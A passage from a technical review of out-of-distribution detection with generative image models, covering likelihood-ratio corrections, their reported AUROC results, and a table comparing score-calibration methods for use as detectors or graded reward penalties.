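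The corrections that use compressed file size or randomly altered images are likelihood ratios of this kind, and other researchers have used a broad collection of 80 million small pictures as the background. Bergamin and colleagues object that all of these require some knowledge of what OOD data look like, and the results support their objection. When Morningstar and colleagues used altered images as the background for a VAE trained on MNIST, its AUROC against clothing fell from 0.998 to 0.404. For Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the ratio left the AUROC at 0.064. Morningstar and colleagues suggest that the method may work better for models that predict an image pixel by pixel. The compression correction lowered the AUROC against SVHN from 0.179 to 0.077 for Bomatter and colleagues' flow trained on CelebA, a model that the correction's inventors had not tried.

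In practice, a likelihood ratio needs a threshold from held-out data like any other score, because image models can be wrong by hundreds of nats. If the models of ID and OOD data were both accurate, the ratio would be the only score here with an absolute meaning. A log-ratio of zero would mean that both models fit the input equally well, and each nat would change the odds by a factor of 2.72. A penalty in nats could then stay the same when the models change.

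### Comparing the methods

Most of these researchers tested detectors, not reward penalties, so the last column of the table is derived from the formulas. "Later shift" means a change in the ID data after calibration.

| Method | Offset | Spread | Ranking of inputs | Later shift | Use as a graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out percentile | Removed | Removed for yes-or-no decisions only | Unchanged | Not handled | Yes, but its strength depends on the spread |
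| Mean and standard deviation | Removed | Removed, but not the shape | Unchanged | Not handled | Yes |
| Conformal p-value | Removed | Removed, including the shape | Unchanged, apart from ties | Handled only with density-ratio weights | Yes, until it reaches 1/(n + 1) |
| Typicality test | Removed | Removed by the percentile limit | High likelihoods also count as OOD | Not handled | Yes, after dividing by the spread |
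| Density of states estimation | Removed | Removed | Depends on the chosen statistics | Not handled | Possible, but its scale needs checking |
| Combined p-values and noise test | Removed | Removed | Depends on the chosen tests | Not handled | Yes, until the scores reach their limit |
| Likelihood ratio | Removed if both models share it | Not removed in general | Depends on the background model | Not handled | Yes, if both models are accurate |
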